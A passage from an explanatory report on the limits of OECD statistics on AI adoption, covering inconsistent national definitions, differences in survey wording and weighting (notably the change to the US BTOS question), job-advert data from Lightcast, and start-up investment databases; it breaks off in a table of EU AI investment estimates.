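# Criticisms and limits of OECD AI measurement: definitions, comparability and data gaps

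## What the OECD measures and how countries define AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose members are mostly high-income democracies. It drafts common standards for governments and publishes statistics that let them compare themselves with each other. Those statistics now cover how many firms and people use artificial intelligence (AI), which AI skills employers look for, how much investors put into AI, how much computing power supports it and what AI systems can do.

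The OECD compiles AI data that national statistical offices collect, and buys or borrows much of the rest from private companies. Most of its AI figures therefore don't come from a single survey that asked the same question in every country. Whether countries' figures are comparable depends on choices made by those who collected the data, starting with how they defined AI for respondents.

### Who collects the data

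Most OECD figures on AI use come from ICT usage surveys, which national statistical offices run regularly to measure how firms or people use information and communication technology, for instance whether they sell online or pay for cloud services. The offices added questions on AI recently. The answers give an adoption rate, which is the share of firms, workers or people who report using AI, as defined by a given question and reference period.

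According to the *Statistical Annex* (2024) to the OECD's Digital Economy Outlook, 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada and Brazil, send their survey results directly to the OECD. For 26 other members, and for Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, the OECD uses data already published by Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. National institutes run the European surveys every year, using a model questionnaire from Eurostat (2025). The business survey, here called the EU enterprise survey, covers firms with at least 10 employees. The OECD also has a model survey, which is the basis for the indicators, according to the notes to its *ICT Access and Use by Businesses* database. But a model survey is optional, and each office decides what to ask and whom to survey.

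The OECD runs some surveys itself. One is Truth Quest, which tests how well adults recognise false claims online, including claims written by generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request.

A committee of national delegates, the Working Party on Digital Economy, Measurement and Analysis (WPDEMA), is responsible for digital statistics. It appears in older documents as the Working Party on Measurement and Analysis of the Digital Economy. The name changed around 2024. The OECD economist Nicolas Benoit used the old abbreviation in his late 2023 slides, *OECD Work on Measuring E-commerce and the Digital Economy* (Benoit, 2023), and the new one a year later under the same title (Benoit, 2024).

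The OECD also runs a separate public website, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, with material that no statistical office gathers. The site publishes live data, a collection of national AI policies, a record of AI incidents and work on an AI Index. Many of its charts use data from private sources such as LinkedIn and the job-advert site Adzuna.

### A definition written for policy

In May 2019 the OECD adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles for trustworthy AI. To specify what the principles applied to, the Recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with varying levels of autonomy.

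OECD member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023. The definition no longer describes objectives as "human-defined" and allows them to be "explicit or implicit". A system qualifies if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the list of outputs now includes "content", to cover generative AI. The new wording also allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment. The techniques the OECD counts as AI include machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, and "knowledge-based approaches", a much older group of methods that reason from facts and rules written by people.

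The breadth of the OECD definition suits a policy text, because officials can debate borderline cases later. A memorandum on the revision explains that the aim is to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation (OECD, 2024). Statistical offices can't defer borderline cases in this way, because their questionnaires go to a head of IT or a bookkeeper who has to answer yes or no and may not know whether the firm's payroll software "infers" anything.

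The G20's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Official Statistics*, an issues note for a workshop in February 2021, states that the OECD's 2019 wording is not a statistical or operational definition. It adds that a short definition stays abstract, while examples make it concrete but longer, and that respondents already often skip introductory text. Eurostat found the available definitions too complicated for its 2020 survey and placed its AI questions among those on big data and robotics, before giving AI its own module in 2021.

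AI is easier to count when the measure doesn't depend on survey answers. The same note describes how Baruffaldi and colleagues (2020), working for the OECD, identified AI research. They built 168 groups of AI terms and counted a scientific paper as AI if its abstract contained terms from at least two groups. Specialists can dispute the list of terms, but the rule treats Korean and French abstracts the same way, while a survey question doesn't guarantee that consistency across countries.

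### Nine definitions

Ek and Montagnier (2021) wrote in *AI Measurement in ICT Usage Surveys*, a review for the OECD, that "there is no official statistical definition of AI". They compared nine texts: the OECD's, Eurostat's, and those that official surveys used in Canada, Denmark, France, Israel, Japan, Korea and Sweden.

Some of the nine definitions were similar. Eurostat stayed close to the OECD wording and added examples. Canada and Sweden shared Eurostat's division between pure software and AI inside a device, but referred to systems that "display intelligent behaviour", a phrase Eurostat did not use. Others took different approaches. France defined AI as technologies for the "computerization of cognitive tasks traditionally performed by humans". Japan's ministry defined it as "something that can perform, learn, infer, recognize, judge, etc." Statistics Denmark referred to software that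 "thinks", using its own quotation marks around the word. Only the OECD, Eurostat and Israel mentioned prediction.

Loose phrasing matters because the examples suggest that countries had different products in mind. Korea's text listed voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Samsung's Bixby. Statistics Sweden wanted to measure deliberate use, so it told respondents to leave out personal virtual assistants, search engines and mobile apps. A firm whose only AI was the assistant on a manager's phone therefore had grounds to answer yes in Korea but was told to answer no in Sweden.

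The questions varied as well. Canada listed AI among "emerging technologies". The French institute INSEE asked about software and equipment "incorporating AI technologies", which could lead a firm to count AI built into a machine it had bought. Japan put AI and the Internet of Things (devices that collect data over a network) into one grid. The US Census Bureau's first attempt, covering 2017, did not use the words "artificial intelligence" and asked instead about components such as machine learning. Ek and Montagnier compared the text of the questions but did not test different wordings on the same firms. Their review therefore shows that countries asked different things, but not by how many percentage points this changed the results.

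### When the examples become the definition

Statistics Sweden used cognitive testing to check how respondents understood its text before the survey went out. Fifteen firms of different sizes, regions and industries took part, along with five public bodies.

Most respondents understood the definition well enough to answer. Firms in the ICT industry already had a working idea of AI, as did parts of the public sector such as medicine. Respondents who did not work directly with ICT or digital services had more trouble. They tended to answer from the examples and pay less attention to the definition. Someone who reads "facial recognition" and "self-driving vehicles" as a list of requirements will answer no, even if their firm uses machine learning to detect fraud.

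The office had added the examples because respondents who knew little about AI could not otherwise tell when a larger system used AI, so the office revised the list rather than deleting it. It added security systems and diagnostics and named related technologies such as machine learning. It also concluded that experimental use should count, since many applications were still in development.

Twenty organisations are too few to show how common the misreading is, and the test covered only one country's wording. Still, the same misreading could plausibly occur well beyond Sweden, because five of the nine definitions contained examples and almost no two lists of examples matched.

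### AI inside other software

Better-worded questions cannot help respondents who do not know whether their firm uses AI. AI is usually built into other products, such as translation tools, camera systems or accounting packages, and Ek and Montagnier noted that people in firms may use it without knowing. They thought some AI components were so deeply embedded that surveys were unlikely to detect them. Statistics Sweden also found AI hard to trace in firms' accounting systems and advised respondents to ask colleagues.

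The problem has since grown. *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of ITU slides, lists it among the main difficulties: many tools now contain AI "or claim to do so", and respondents must separate AI from ordinary algorithms and background automation. Hidden AI leads to undercounting, while a supplier's marketing can persuade customers to report using AI when a product contains very little of it.

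Statisticians have largely responded by narrowing what they try to measure. An expert group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, recommended in its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) that household surveys ask only about "conscious use", where people know that they are using AI. The group accepted this as a real limitation. Adoption rates measured this way can also rise because more people learn that software they already use is called AI.

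### Who was counted

The national figures would have differed even if every country had used one definition and every respondent had understood it, because the surveys covered different populations. The results that Ek and Montagnier collected date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT, so they are useful as history but not as a guide to adoption today.

| Country and year | Who was surveyed | Adoption rate | Rate in a middle size band |
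|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | firms with 20 or more employees | 4.0% | 7.1% (100–249 employees) |
| Denmark, 2019 | firms with 10 or more | 6.0% | 12.1% (100–249) |
| France, 2018 | firms with 10 or more | 11.4% | 14.3% (100–249) |
| Japan, 2017 | firms with 100 or more | 14.1% | 14.2% (100–299) |
| Korea, 2017 | establishments with 10 or more | 1.5% | 1.1% (50–249) |
| Korea, 2018 | establishments with 10 or more | 2.1% | 3.6% (50–249) |

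Read down the third column, and Japan leads with more than nine times Korea's rate for the same year. But Japan's ministry did not survey firms with fewer than 100 employees, and in most countries large firms took up AI first. Denmark shows how much this matters. Its rate was 13.1% among firms with 100 to 299 employees and 23.2% among those with 300 or more. Under Japan's cut-off the Danish figure would have fallen somewhere between those two numbers, so at least double the published 6.0%, and Japan's lead of eight points would have shrunk to one at most. (The Danish survey is two years younger, which flatters Denmark a little.)

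Korea's figure comes from a survey of establishments, meaning single sites such as a plant, a shop or a head office, rather than firms. If a retailer forecasts demand with AI at its headquarters and has nine shops that do not use AI, it would count as one user out of one in a survey of firms, but one out of ten in a survey of establishments that reached every site.

Differences in coverage do not explain everything. Among Korean establishments with 250 or more employees, 5.4% reported using AI in 2017, well below the 13.6% of Japanese firms with 300 or more. A year later the Korean figure was 13.9%, and it is hard to attribute the whole rise to adoption without knowing how many of these establishments responded. France and Denmark both surveyed firms with 10 or more employees, yet among firms with 10 to 49 employees the French rate was 10.8% and the Danish rate 4.8%. Part of that gap may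 come from the French question, which asked about equipment "incorporating" AI, and part may be a real difference between the two economies. Ek and Montagnier also allowed for real differences, since countries vary in their industries and in their use of complementary technologies such as cloud computing. The published figures are not enough to work out how much each cause contributes to a gap.

Still, official surveys had a clear advantage over the commercial alternatives of the time, because statistical offices publish their questions and state which population they cover. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2019 that 58% of firms in its global survey had built AI into at least one process or product, but Ek and Montagnier thought the surveyed firms were probably McKinsey's own customers.

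### Is there an official definition now?

The national accounts, the framework behind gross domestic product, now have a standard definition of AI. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted a new version, the *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), in June 2025, and a news report, Dinero's *IMF introduces new economic standards to better measure digital assets*, lists the definition among its contents. Strassner's *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* explains that the revision also gives AI its own line within computer software. These changes are for valuing AI as an asset and don't include a method for asking businesses, such as hairdressers or haulage companies, whether they use it.

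For household surveys, the ITU's experts considered the OECD definition but preferred a simpler one, which Statistics Austria had adapted from the European Parliament, about technologies that "imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity". They recommended that questionnaire designers and interviewers know the definition but that respondents never see such language. Respondents should instead be asked about specific things they may have done, such as using a chatbot to find information. Several surveys already do this and name products like ChatGPT and Copilot. The ITU warned that lists of activities need frequent updating, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

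Business surveys, which produce the most cited adoption rates, still had no agreed definition of AI at the end of 2025. Benoit (2025), in *OECD Work on Measuring E-commerce and the Digital Economy*, reported that the working party was preparing a handbook on measuring AI and had planned a workshop on definitions for April 2026. The definition for statistical surveys was among the issues under discussion for the handbook. The OECD was also considering a new AI module for its model surveys. Any statistical office that changes its question to match will have a break in series, meaning that its new figures will not be comparable with its earlier ones.

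## Official surveys: wording, weighting and delay

The OECD's headline figure is that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. The figure covers member countries "where data are available", but the OECD's release does not list those countries.

The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium‑sized enterprises* (2025), a discussion paper for the G7 governments, explains the method behind the series up to 2024. The OECD takes an unweighted average of countries' adoption rates among firms with at least 10 employees, so Estonia counts as much as Germany. The group of countries also changes from year to year. If a country with low adoption drops out, the average rises even if no firm has changed its use of AI.

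The OECD's 2025 average probably leaves out the United States, its largest member. In July 2025 the newest American figure in the OECD's database was from 2021. Japan's was also from 2021, the United Kingdom's from 2020 and Canada's from 2023. The OECD may have added newer American data since then, but the average is close to the EU's own 2025 rate of 20%, which is consistent with the United States being left out.

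To compare G7 countries, the OECD used national surveys with more recent data, but urged "great caution" with them. Japan's ministry counts firms that have introduced "IoT and AI systems or services", so a firm with networked sensors but no AI might answer yes. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) puts British adoption at 13% to 28%, depending on the survey, and American adoption at 7.2%.

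In surveys, American workers report more AI use than European workers, even though comparing that 7.2% with the OECD's 20.2% makes American firms look far behind. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in early 2026 and found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, against 32% across six European countries.

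### One phrase in the American survey

The main source on AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks among firms of all sizes. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write its adverts could truthfully answer no.

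In November 2025 the Bureau replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a summary by the same economists as *Mind the Gap*. They write that the Bureau had meant the old question to cover more than production, but expert feedback and testing suggested that respondents read it narrowly. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives a slightly different history, in which the Bureau chose cautious wording to capture significant use and exclude casual use.

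Allen treats the results as a legacy series and a new series, with a break between them. No single factor converts one into the other, because the new wording affected industries differently. The measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Firms with one to four employees also went from above-average adoption rates under the old question to below-average rates under the new one.

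### The missing half of American adoption

The EU enterprise survey gives some idea of how much AI use goes uncounted when a survey asks only about production. It asks firms which of eight AI technologies they use, and then which business functions they use AI for. In early 2025, 20% of EU firms reported using at least one of the technologies, but only 4% reported using AI in production. Marketing and sales was the most common purpose.

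Bick and colleagues measured how the share of firms using AI in production relates to the share using it for any purpose across European countries. They applied that relationship to the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, and projected that 34% used it for any purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. But when the Census Bureau asked firms that November about AI use in any business function, it found half that share.

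Bick and colleagues considered several reasons for the shortfall and dismissed firm size, although their own figures partly support it. Limiting the American data to firms with at least 10 employees, as in the EU survey, lowers the projection from 34.0% to 30.0% and raises the November result from 17.3% to 19.4%. Each adjustment is small, as they point out, but together they cut the gap by more than a third, from 16.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

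The list of technologies probably matters more. In the winter of 2023–24 the Census Bureau added a supplement to the BTOS that named 18 kinds of AI, and 8.8% of firms reported using at least one in production, compared with 5.0% on the standard question at the time. If the same ratio held for the new question, 17.3% would become about 30%, close to the projection. However, the supplement also asked about the last six months instead of the last two weeks, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the list and how much from the longer period. The reference period could also affect the European comparison, since Eurostat asks what firms use now without defining "now".

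A second supplement, in the winter of 2025–26, asked about AI use in 15 named business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function over that period, barely above the single question's result, and that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some respondents evidently know that staff use AI but do not count this as use by the business.

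Another possibility is that the wrong people fill in the American form. Eurostat asks for a decision maker responsible for IT, while the Census Bureau does not specify who should reply. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in four countries and found far higher adoption than official surveys had, including 78% in the United States and 65% in Germany. They suggested that executives know more about what their firms do.

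The German results count against this explanation. Eurostat's respondents should also know what their firms use, yet the EU enterprise survey found that 26% of German firms used AI. The list of technologies cannot explain the difference either, because Yotzov and colleagues used a similar one. They found that 46% of German firms generated text with AI, compared with 9% for the closest item in the EU survey. For machine learning, the figures were 21% and 6%. Bick and colleagues suspect that the executive survey contains too many large firms. They also note that it asked executives about their own use of AI first, which may have led some to report personal use as the firm's.

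The projection is also weak because it assumes that American and European respondents define production the same way. Eurostat's examples for that category include predictive maintenance, defect detection and assembly robots, while the Census Bureau's examples were general technologies such as machine learning and virtual agents. A law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot might well have answered yes in the United States, where drafting is the service it sells, but ticked "administration" in Europe. The American 7% would then already include uses that the projection adds again. The St. Louis Fed economists also report that the 10% rate the old question found in October 2025 would project to 45.4%, which is even further from the 17% measured a month later.

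The evidence indicates that the old American question missed a large amount of AI use, and that the new one probably still captures less than Eurostat's list would. But the 34% is a projection and should not be used in place of a missing American figure in an international table.

A randomised test can isolate the effect of one difference in survey design, whereas surveys compared with each other always differ in several ways. In a randomised test on workers, Bick and colleagues asked some respondents whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it, and asked others about use straight away. The first group reported less use, perhaps because some people guessed that saying they had not heard of it would spare them further questions. Both groups had seen the same definition, so the order of the questions changed the result.

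### Firms, workers and jobs

Allen compares three American surveys that gave very different adoption rates by the end of 2025: 18% of firms in the BTOS, 41% of workers in a population survey about generative AI, and 78% in the executive survey. The executive survey's figure is employment-weighted, meaning that each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. The BTOS figure is firm-weighted, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as Walmart.

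The choice matters because most American firms are small, but most American employees work for larger ones. The table combines the size shares in Allen's note with adoption rates invented for illustration.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share of executive survey responses | Invented adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 38.2% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 30% |
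| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 19.5% | 35% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 27.4% | 52% |
| **Resulting average** | **18%** | **39%** | **32%** | |

Each average is the sum of every row's share multiplied by its adoption rate. The same answers from the same firms give an average of 18% when every firm counts equally and 39% when firms are weighted by employment. The largest firms contribute less than half a percentage point to the first average and 29 points to the second. In reality the difference is a little smaller. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employment.

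Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. Without the weights, Yotzov and colleagues' American figure falls only to 69%, partly because their sample leans towards larger firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of the population but only 38% of the responses, so a simple average still gives larger firms far more influence than they have in the BTOS.

But the sample's mix of firm sizes doesn't explain a rate as high as 69% either. With the invented rates in the table, a sample like this one would give 32%. Firms of a similar size must have been much more likely to report AI use to Yotzov and colleagues than to the Census Bureau. This is hard to reconcile with the St. Louis Fed economists' view that weighting explains much of the difference. Another possible cause, which Allen mentions, is that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present their firms as users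 of AI.

The 41% figure counts workers who use AI themselves, while an employment-weighted adoption rate counts everyone employed at a firm that uses it. If ten of a company's 1,000 employees use AI, the company adds 1,000 people to the employment-weighted rate but only ten to a survey of workers. Someone who uses a free chatbot without telling their employer counts only in the survey of workers. All three surveys could therefore be accurate and still give different results.

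The national rates behind the OECD's 20.2% count firms equally, as the BTOS figure does, so it is a poor guide to how many people work where AI is in use. In the same data, 52.0% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17.4% of small ones.

### Two OECD figures for small firms

The OECD has also published a much higher figure for smaller businesses. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports that 61% of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) use AI. The figure comes from the D4SME survey, which the OECD runs every year with private partners.

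Those partners include Amazon, the Japanese shopping site Rakuten and the delivery company Wolt, which passed the questionnaire to businesses on their platforms. Every respondent was therefore a customer of a digital platform. Retailers made up 42% of the sample, about twice their share of SMEs in the countries covered. Firm size cannot explain the high AI adoption rate, since 74% of respondents were self-employed or had fewer than 10 staff, and firms that small usually have lower rates.

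The survey drew 2,018 responses from 12 countries, including 1,376 from Japan and 23 from the United States. Bianchini and colleagues gave every country the same weight to stop Japan from dominating the results, but this makes each American response count as much as about 60 Japanese ones. Even if the American responses were a random sample, their margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

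Bianchini and colleagues state that the sample is not representative, though it can still show what kinds of AI online sellers use and what hinders adoption. The 61% becomes misleading when people quote it without that warning, as if it were a newer and higher estimate of what the 17.4% measures.

### How late the questions come

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Eurostat had asked firms about AI in 2021, skipped 2022, and has asked every year since 2023. The missing year mattered little, because the EU rate was about 8% in both 2021 and 2023. Eurostat's list for firms already included software that generates language or code, but it added the generation of pictures, video and sound only in 2025. The EU household survey first asked about generative AI that same year, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

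Timing also affects comparisons within a single year. National offices collect the EU business data in the first quarter, so the "2025" rate describes the start of that year. In the United States, where the BTOS is updated every two weeks, the rate under the old question rose from 7% in early 2025 to about 10% in October. Comparing a European figure for 2025 with an American one from that autumn gives the United States more than six extra months of growth.

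The new item on Eurostat's list raises a further doubt about the rise in EU adoption from 14% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. A firm whose only AI was an image generator counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. Bick and colleagues could not say how much this contributed to the rise. Generating pictures, video and sound was the second most common use of AI in 2025, which suggests a sizeable effect. But the tools had improved greatly since 2024, so many of these firms may have been new users, and their part of the increase would then reflect real growth in adoption.

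A firm that ticked both the new item and another technology would have counted as a user anyway. The doubt is therefore limited to firms that ticked only the new item, since only they could have raised the total. National offices hold the individual answers and could count these firms, which would let Eurostat publish the 2025 rate with and without the new item.

There is a good case for changing survey questions slowly. The ITU slides on the EU surveys describe a balance between capturing new developments and measuring use over time. Because Eurostat kept most of its list, Bick and colleagues could show that the countries ahead in 2021 were mostly still ahead in 2025, and that the gaps between countries had widened. American researchers can't compare firms' adoption before and after November 2025 in the same way. But the unchanged American question consistently missed most marketing and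 office use, and for two years its results encouraged researchers to think that firms were adopting AI slowly.

### The OECD's repairs

The OECD has tried to make adoption data more comparable without waiting for countries to agree on a questionnaire. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) needed adoption rates for their productivity growth forecast in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, but national surveys differed in design and in the purposes of AI use, periods, firm sizes and industries they covered. They therefore narrowed the measure to AI use in core business functions, where several national surveys were similar enough to adjust. The resulting rates for 2024 range from 1.9% in Japan to 6.1% in the United States.

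Filippucci and colleagues imputed the figures for Japan and the United Kingdom because the official data there were missing or too different. They estimated adoption from each country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. Japan's rate, the lowest in the G7, is therefore a prediction based on these characteristics and not a survey result. It is a reasonable input for a forecast, but it is not evidence that weak skills hold back Japanese adoption, because the estimate already assumes a link between skills and adoption.

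Another approach is to go back to the individual survey answers. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, compared 15 OECD countries by having the same computer code run on each country's firm-level data. This method applies the same size bands, industries and statistical methods to every country, and confidential records can stay with the national authorities. They found that larger firms use AI more, and that differences in industry do not explain this. Common code works well for such patterns within countries, but it can't recover answers to questions a country never asked, so national adoption levels still reflect the differences in wording that Ek and Montagnier described.

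The most direct remedy is to ask the same questions in every country. In late 2024 the OECD surveyed over 5,000 SMEs about generative AI in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom, and it describes the results as comparable and representative for each country. Only 29% of the SMEs that used generative AI used it in their core activities, which is further evidence that a question about production would miss much of firms' AI use. This survey is a much better guide to smaller firms than D4SME, but it did not cover large firms or the United States.

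## Private data: job postings, start-up databases, LinkedIn and web traffic

The OECD fills gaps in official statistics with private companies' records, which already cover dozens of countries and change every day, while countries take years to agree on a common survey question. The OECD's *Skills for the Digital Transition* uses online job adverts because they are recent and because they are detailed enough to show demand for "Python programming", where older occupational databases only assess "Knowledge of Informatics".

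Statistical offices usually choose whom to survey from a register of firms or households, so they can estimate who is missing. Private companies' data are a by-product of people advertising jobs, raising money or visiting websites, and no list shows who is missing from them. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards whether the data are representative, by comparing them with official figures for the whole population.

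### How an advert becomes an AI job

The OECD's main supplier of job adverts is Lightcast, an American company formerly called Burning Glass Technologies. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company's software visits job boards and company websites, copies new adverts and discards repeats that appear within 60 days with the same job title, company and location. This removes up to 80% of the collected adverts. Other programs then extract an average of 13 skills from each remaining advert.

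The number of AI jobs counted in online postings depends on which skills researchers require. *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, an OECD working paper (Squicciarini and Nachtigall, 2021), required at least two AI skills from different concepts, only one of which could be a software package. By this rule, American employers posted almost 150,000 AI jobs in 2018. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Lightcast requires only one AI skill in its figures for Stanford University's AI Index, which also include work on AI ethics and governance. An advert that mentions machine learning and no other AI skill counts under Lightcast's rule but not under the OECD paper's, so the two sets of figures should not be joined into one series.

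Small inconsistencies in how skills are labelled can decide whether an advert passes the two-skill test. Squicciarini and Nachtigall found the skill "Supervised Learning (Machine Learning)" sometimes listed alone and sometimes alongside a separate machine learning entry. They did not count the words in parentheses as a second skill. They also found the program Weka labelled as machine learning software only in Singapore, and attributed this to data processing, since Singaporeans presumably use Weka much as Canadians do.

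Lightcast reclassifies all its past adverts every month. When it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it also searched for that skill in adverts from every earlier year. This applies one definition to the whole series, but a 2022 figure downloaded in 2023 may differ from the same figure downloaded today.

### Which vacancies are missing

The OECD has tested these data several times. Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), in *Burning Glass Technologies’ data use in policy-relevant analysis*, compared adverts with official employment by occupation in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2010 to 2019. They judged the data good overall, especially for high-skill occupations, and proposed weights to correct the occupational mix. Employment is an imperfect benchmark, however, because turnover differs between occupations. Waiters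 need replacing more often than judges, so their share of adverts would exceed their share of employment even if the data included every advert.

Two later OECD papers used other benchmarks. *How well do online job postings match national sources* (Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues, 2024) compared Lightcast data with official vacancies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The regional distribution matched considerably better than the distribution by occupation or industry. The weaker match matters most for AI, because AI jobs are concentrated in a few occupations and industries. *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries?* (Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros, 2024) made similar comparisons for ten European countries from 2019 to 2022, using data from statistical offices and labour agencies.

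According to its own tests, Lightcast has captured on average 99.1% as many American jobs each month since 2013 as the government's survey of job openings. Yet Squicciarini and Nachtigall cite an estimate that only 60% to 70% of American openings in 2013 appeared online. Both figures can be right, because the 99.1% compares two totals and does not match individual jobs. An advert for a job that is no longer open can offset an unadvertised vacancy in the totals.

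The missing vacancies are mostly in manual and lower-paid work. Lightcast says it may under-represent construction and food preparation in the United States. In Singapore, its occupational mix has a correlation of 0.81 with official data, but it includes too many professionals and too few cleaners and labourers. Jobs and Skills Australia's *New vacancy data uncovers hidden labour demand* reports 26,900 online adverts for automotive and engineering trades in the November 2025 quarter, against an estimated 40,100 vacancies. Healthcare workers and teachers are also less likely to appear in online adverts, while IT jobs may be over-represented, according to a Eurostat warning reported in Cyprus Mail's *Sales managers top EU job vacancy rate* (2025).

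These gaps inflate the share of adverts that ask for AI skills. *Skills for the Digital Transition* cites estimates that 80% to 90% of American vacancies requiring a degree appear online, against 40% to 60% of those requiring only a high school diploma. Suppose a country has 1,000 vacancies, half of them for graduates, and ten of the graduate jobs involve AI, so the true AI share is 1%. If 85% of the graduate jobs and 50% of the others appear online, the share measured from adverts is about 1.3%. In a second country with the same vacancies, where only 30% of the non-graduate jobs appear online, it is about 1.5%. Demand for AI skills seems higher in the second country only because its employers advertise fewer non-graduate jobs online.

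Squicciarini and Nachtigall did not apply the occupational weights because they assumed that employers post most if not all AI jobs online. But Italian research by the staffing company Randstad, described in *Skills for the Digital Transition*, found that firms often recruit programmers through universities and personal contacts. A start-up might advertise for one senior developer, who then hires former colleagues. In that case the adverts miss AI jobs as well as cleaning jobs, and the measured share of AI jobs could be too high or too low.

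Lightcast keeps adding websites, which also weakens comparisons over time. Lightcast's *Global Job Posting Start Month* lists expansions in the United Kingdom in 2013 and 2018, Spain in 2022 and Sweden in 2023. The number of adverts can jump in those years without any change in hiring. This affects the AI share of adverts less than the count, but the share still changes if the new websites carry a different mix of jobs.

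### Adverts, hires and AI use

Lightcast describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing", which is not the same as vacancies. One advert may lead to several hires or to none. In Lightcast's example, an advert that a company posts on different sites every day for a year would be counted six times, because the check for duplicates restarts after 60 days.

Adverts are an even weaker guide to how many firms use AI. *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* found that AI jobs made up less than 1% of online vacancies between 2019 and 2022, whereas the OECD's adoption rate for firms was 20.2% in 2025. The later date may explain part of the gap, but firms can also adopt AI without hiring specialists. An accountancy firm that subscribes to a chatbot has no reason to hire a machine learning engineer and may train its existing staff instead. AI adverts mostly show demand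 for people who build, adapt or manage AI systems. This is useful for planning university courses, but it is a poor measure of the spread of ready-made tools.

Outside researchers also have trouble checking such figures. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, complain that job advert datasets are hard to obtain and are not built in a standard or transparent way. They published open-source tools for extracting skills and occupations, and applied them to more than 155 million adverts from the US National Labor Exchange. The OECD would need similar open data from many countries before it could replace a commercial supplier.

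### Start-up databases

Figures on AI investment are often based on databases of deals between start-ups and investors. An early OECD estimate put private equity investment in AI start-ups at more than $50 billion, with annual investment doubling from 2016 to 2017. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) names the financial data company Preqin as a source on venture capital and private equity in AI firms.

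Companies and investors supply part of the information in start-up databases such as Crunchbase, which lets them add and edit their own entries. A start-up looking for investors has much more reason to keep its profile up to date than a firm that funds its growth from sales. Some deals are recorded months late, so the latest quarter can show a fall in deals that disappears once the late entries are added. Coverage also tends to be better where founders deal with international investors and the English-language press, so it favours the United States and Britain over countries where firms borrow from local banks.

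Start-up databases commonly label companies as AI firms based on how the companies describe themselves, and companies have more reason to mention AI when investors are looking for AI firms. Measured AI investment can therefore rise partly because existing software companies have rewritten their profiles. Companies that use AI in only some of their products are also hard to classify. If a hospital supplier uses AI in one of its ten products, counting the whole deal overstates AI investment and leaving it out understates it.

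Even a perfect record of venture deals would leave out most spending on AI. It would not include a bank's own fraud detection team, a university laboratory or a data centre that Google pays for out of profits. Companies often keep such spending secret, as Fonteneau and colleagues note, and the accounts of firms that also do things other than AI are hard to interpret.

### The OECD's estimate for the EU

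Fonteneau and colleagues tried to estimate this wider spending without using deal records. They took each EU country's total spending, mostly from official statistics, on ten items, including software, research, computer hardware and the pay of ICT specialists. They multiplied each total by an estimated AI share. France, for example, invested about €91 billion in software and databases in 2023. Its AI patents equalled 20.7% of its ICT patents, so the method attributes about €18.9 billion of that spending to AI.

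The EU invested an estimated €257 billion in AI in 2023, 73% of it private. An earlier estimate by the European Commission's research centre, also based on national accounts, was €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020. The earlier study put annual growth at 20% to 28%, and even the higher rate would have turned €16 billion into only about €34 billion by 2023, so growth can't explain the difference. Fonteneau and colleagues say their broad definition of AI may make their figures higher than others. They also define "investment" more broadly than in the national accounts, counting ICT specialists' pay and spending on brands and product design.

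The AI shares matter most, and several of them are implausible:

| Country | AI patents as a ratio of ICT patents | Estimated AI share of ICT specialists | AI investment, main estimate | AI investment, alternative shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.205 | 24.3% | €59.2 billion | €61.8 billion |
| France | 0.207 | 9.3% | €44.1 billion | €36.7 billion |
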